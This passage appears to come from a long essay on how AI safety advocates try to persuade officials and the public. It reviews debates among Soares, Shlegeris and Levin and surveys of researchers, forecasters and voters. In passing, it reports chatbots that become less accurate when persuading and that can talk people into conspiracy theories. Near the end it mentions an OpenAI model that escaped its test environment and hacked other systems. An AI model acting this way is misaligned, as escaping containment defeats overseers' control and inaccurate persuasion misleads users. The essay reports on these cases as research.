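By 2025 people in AI safety were mainly arguing about what to tell officials, and few still questioned whether to try to persuade them. In an essay on LessWrong that summer, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people worried about AI to speak with the courage of their convictions. He thought many of them feared that the race to superintelligence would kill everyone, but talked to officials about lesser dangers, such as AI helping someone make a bioweapon, because these seemed easier to accept.

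Soares considered this a grave mistake. Listeners notice when advocates leave out their real worries, and an advocate who spends a year warning about bioweapons will find it awkward to then say that everyone is going to die. He suspected that many advocates mistook their own discomfort at saying something radical for evidence that it would be badly received. At a dinner in late 2024, plain talk about superintelligence had gone over better than the other guests expected.

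If Soares is right, much of the 2022 dispute goes away, because the honest argument is also the effective one. His complaint about bioweapons is close to Yudkowsky's point about the boxes. An advocate who raises only the most acceptable of several true concerns has filtered the evidence, and the official misunderstands why the advocate came.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought Soares's claim was "obviously false" if it meant that people should always describe an issue exactly as they see it, whatever the audience, though he thought this might be good advice for Soares himself. He also warned against treating a belief as obvious in front of people who have never considered it, because they may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend.

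Soares and Shlegeris disagreed most about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares would have written it explicitly around the threat of extinction. He argued that the actual bill implied that annual safety reports could more or less solve the problem. He recalled saying at the time that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. Shlegeris thought the actual bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and that a stronger one would have been easier to attack and would not have won over any opponents.

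They also had different explanations for why officials had become more willing to listen, though neither explanation leaves much of a role for slogans. Shlegeris attributed the change almost entirely to better AI. Soares partly credited people who had been showing politicians alarming demonstrations for two years, and said that congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in summer 2023.

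Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, had earlier questioned the Overton window model itself. Under that model, a radical proposal shifts the range of acceptable ideas towards it, making moderate versions look reasonable. Levin thought a radical proposal could just as easily make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable. Policymakers have very little time and rely heavily on signals of credibility and consensus, so they may dismiss the moderate version along with the radical one. In his experience, the more effective people in Washington looked for small wins that were good in themselves and reduced what they would need to ask for later. Levin knew of little systematic evidence either way.

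Soares's advice also works differently for people less pessimistic than he is. One commenter on his essay, who put the risk nearer 25 percent than 90, compared the call to stop AI with left-wing Iranians' insistence that the Shah's regime had to end. The commenter thought the Iranians were right in a sense, but that how the regime ended mattered enormously. The commenter could not honestly tell officials that the race was ridiculous and should stop without also saying what should happen next, which would take more than 25 words.

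## What later tests show about changing minds

No known study has measured how the contest's entries affected anyone's views. The organisers promised audience tests but never reported them, so the best evidence comes from other people's tests of similar arguments, mostly on researchers, forecasters and the public. There is little evidence on lawmakers beyond a campaign group's account of its own meetings, and almost none on tech executives.

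### Researchers

Around March 2022, just before the contest opened, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers. Gates took them through the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. The interviews produced a useful collection of objections, such as the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, but they were a poor way to measure persuasion.

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, published that December, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences to rate introductory readings. The researchers scored each reading from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith,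 which effective altruists tend to admire, did worst. The researchers wanted to hear from people in their own field and see empirical evidence, and many disliked philosophical approaches and any emphasis on fear.

Commenters soon noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could enjoy all of them and carry on as before. One commenter concluded that the researchers objected more to the content of the arguments than to their presentation. Another would have asked how much the reading had changed the person's mind instead of asking about agreement.

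The quarrel from the contest thread also resumed. One person suggested beginning with uncontroversial points and letting researchers work out the implications. Another found this frightening and wrote that if the arguments' strength did not depend on their being true, "we should burn them with fire".

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured changes of mind. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements based on objections from Gates's interviews, read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that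 mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a shift of a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but would probably have detected a large one.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of those surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that self-preservation and similar aims help with almost any goal. People who knew the idea better were a little less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. This fits the organisers' belief that the field lacked good introductions. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason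 to read about it.

The survey also shows how hard it is to say what researchers think. Before the reading, 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Forecasters

Longer arguments might change minds even if short readings do little. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to Schukraft, so it overlapped with the judging of the contest. Superforecasters and experts on various risks estimated probabilities, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their estimates. Those who argued and forecast well earned money.

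After months of this, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The institute reported that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

Some participants blamed the format of the tournament, which covered dozens of questions about many kinds of catastrophe. One participant recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. A biology expert could not make the full argument for worrying about engineered pandemics, partly because rules barred sharing dangerous information.

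The institute therefore ran a second exercise in 2023, on AI alone, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent among the worried participants and rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. The participants had far more time than an official would give to a paragraph, and far more practice at resisting bad arguments. Their disagreement seems to have come from general views about how fast the world changes and how much evidence an unusual claim needs, which no single argument about AI could change much.

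### The public and lawmakers

The test closest to the contest's format came from the research group AI Impacts in September 2024. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the group showed people short arguments that AI is an existential risk and asked them to estimate the probability of disaster before and after. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it.

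An earlier round had the opposite result. In it, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, although many of them said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts now thinks this was because it had listed counterarguments under each argument. When it removed them, estimates rose on the whole. The first round had only 40 people, and other things may have changed between rounds. Still, whether the arguments raised or lowered people's estimates seems to have depended on whether they also saw counterarguments, which roughly fits John's complaint about one-sided prizes.

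Headlines have a small effect too. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who saw five headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat rated AI's capability to cause catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They still worried about bias, misinformation and job losses, and rated these as more likely than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that existential risk messages distract people from present harms, as critics often say they do.

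A live event can apparently change views more. In March 2026 Nate Soares, whose advice to speak frankly is discussed above, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the survey answers of 89 people from before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

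| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The pattern fits the guess that people who have never heard the argument are the easiest to persuade, though the 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people. The event is also weak evidence because it had no control group, the speaker helped write up the results, and people answered just after listening to him. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and began with a median estimate ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Counterarguments seem to have lowered estimates in the AI Impacts survey, but they did not lower this audience's, perhaps because Soares was there to answer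 them.

It is also unclear how long such changes last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people argue with strangers by text message about British policy issues, then contacted the strangers again five to ten months later. The human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, had moved opinions by an average of 7.3 points out of 100. At the follow-up the effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If Soares's six points faded at the same rate, almost nothing would be left by the end of the year.

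Campaigners often care less about beliefs than about whether people will sign a petition or call their representative. Messages about extinction do badly on that measure. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of six themes. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a similar result from a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested.

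Such rankings are useful to someone organising a protest, but the contest organisers wanted to reach officials, executives and researchers, whose jobs already give them ways to act. A message that ranks last can still persuade a few people. A campaign about jobs and children might also win support for AI laws without telling anyone about existential risk, which is the sort of omission Soares warned against.

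ControlAI, a campaign group, took the franker approach with British politicians. In 2025 it published an account of briefing more than 70 of them on the threat from AI, and reported that few were up to date on the subject but many were willing to listen. The group chose which meetings to describe, had no comparison group, and had an interest in showing that its method worked. It also used no fixed script, and the account's author said no two conversations were the same, so nobody can tell which arguments helped. The account does show that politicians will sit through a conversation about extinction, which some advocates had doubted.

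### Does persuasion cost accuracy?

The contest's critics feared that people who aim to persuade will say things that aren't true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this with chatbots. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used another AI system to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

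The models persuaded best when the researchers told them to supply plenty of facts and evidence, rather than tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. This instruction also made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

| Change to the model | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
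|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade best from at least 12 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to invent facts | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

In the last row, telling a model to invent falsehoods did not make it more persuasive, so falsehoods were probably not what persuaded people. More likely, people respond to the number of claims, and a model gets more claims wrong when it has to produce many of them quickly.

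The pressure to pile up claims, which seems to have caused most of the trouble with chatbots, hardly applies to a slogan written for a contest. A one-liner of 25 words has room for one or two claims, and a paragraph for perhaps five or six. An entrant has weeks to check them, and in this contest a second group of people checked them again.

Selecting for persuasiveness still lowers accuracy. In the test in the table's second row, software kept the most persuasive of about a dozen replies, much as the contest's judges kept about one entry in ten. Accuracy fell even though nobody had asked for falsehoods. The judges may well have avoided this, since the fall was small and the software did no fact-checking. Their checking would not have corrected for filtered evidence, but it would have made the entries little less persuasive, because true claims seem to persuade about as well as false ones.

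The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this for human persuaders. Among both people and chatbots, those who made more checkable claims persuaded more, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about equal effects. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them led debaters to make 54 percent more claims but did not make them significantly more persuasive, so the link may not be simply causal.

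In the same experiments, though, listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other person had lied or made things up. Readers therefore probably won't catch mistakes as an organiser might hope. The result also counts against Scott Alexander's idea that argument favours the side that is right.

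*Just the Facts* (2026) reports that chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy beliefs in several different styles, and did clearly worse only when told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. But in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and it could persuade them in both directions. The researchers corrected the chatbot's false claims afterwards.

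Evidence seems to persuade better than empty rhetoric, which is more encouraging for entrants who wrote paragraphs than for those who wrote slogans. In *Just the Facts*, a model that kept its replies short was about as persuasive as one that used twice as many words, but the short replies still totaled nearly 600 words per conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. The message alone still moved opinions by about 7 points, so a paragraph can change minds somewhat, at least on ordinary political questions and for a short time.

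### Arguments or events

The best-known short message about AI risk is the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. At 22 words, it would have qualified as a one-liner in the contest a year earlier. People took it seriously because hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement itself gives no reason to believe that AI could cause extinction.

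Kestin and Soares report that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters polled that July agreed with the statement. The following year, only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. It is less clear that the signatures changed anyone's mind. When AI Impacts compared its short arguments, the appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. The strongest arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control.

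A statement like this can also make it safer for other people to raise the subject. A survey that asks strangers for probabilities would miss that effect. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to talk about other things, accept that the Statement won more attention than any similar effort, but point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low afterwards. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Search counts are a crude measure of concern, but these deaths seem to have raised it more than years of warnings had.

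Events can also change well-informed people's minds. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason.

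Patel had interviewed many leading AI researchers and had heard the arguments for short timelines long before he changed his mind, so new evidence probably made the difference. But he still needed an argument to connect the results in mathematics to AI research. A computer can check a proof, but it is often hard to tell whether a research idea was good, so someone could accept all the results in mathematics and still deny that AI research would go the same way. Moreover, Patel changed his mind about how soon such systems would arrive, and a person can expect them by 2030 without expecting them to be dangerous.

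Polls from 2026 suggest that the public wants more caution. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, in which majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards and 86 percent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. A June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, published by the research programme RAi UK, found people becoming more cautious about AI. These polls don't show that people had come to fear extinction, since people can want an off switch for many reasons.

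A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and existential threats were not the main answer, according to RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* In other surveys, the typical researcher gives extinction or something similar a 5 percent chance. The findings are compatible, since someone can believe that and still name misinformation first because it is already happening. But the result suggests that existential risk is not the chief concern of the audience the organisers most wanted to reach, despite several years of arguments and events.

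Campaigners now combine warnings about present harms and future catastrophe. The consultancy Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that summer with conservative and liberal Americans. The message that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only afterwards turned to future catastrophe. Entrants in 2022 had no such incident to cite and relied instead on examples involving gorillas, Tetris and the Wright brothers.
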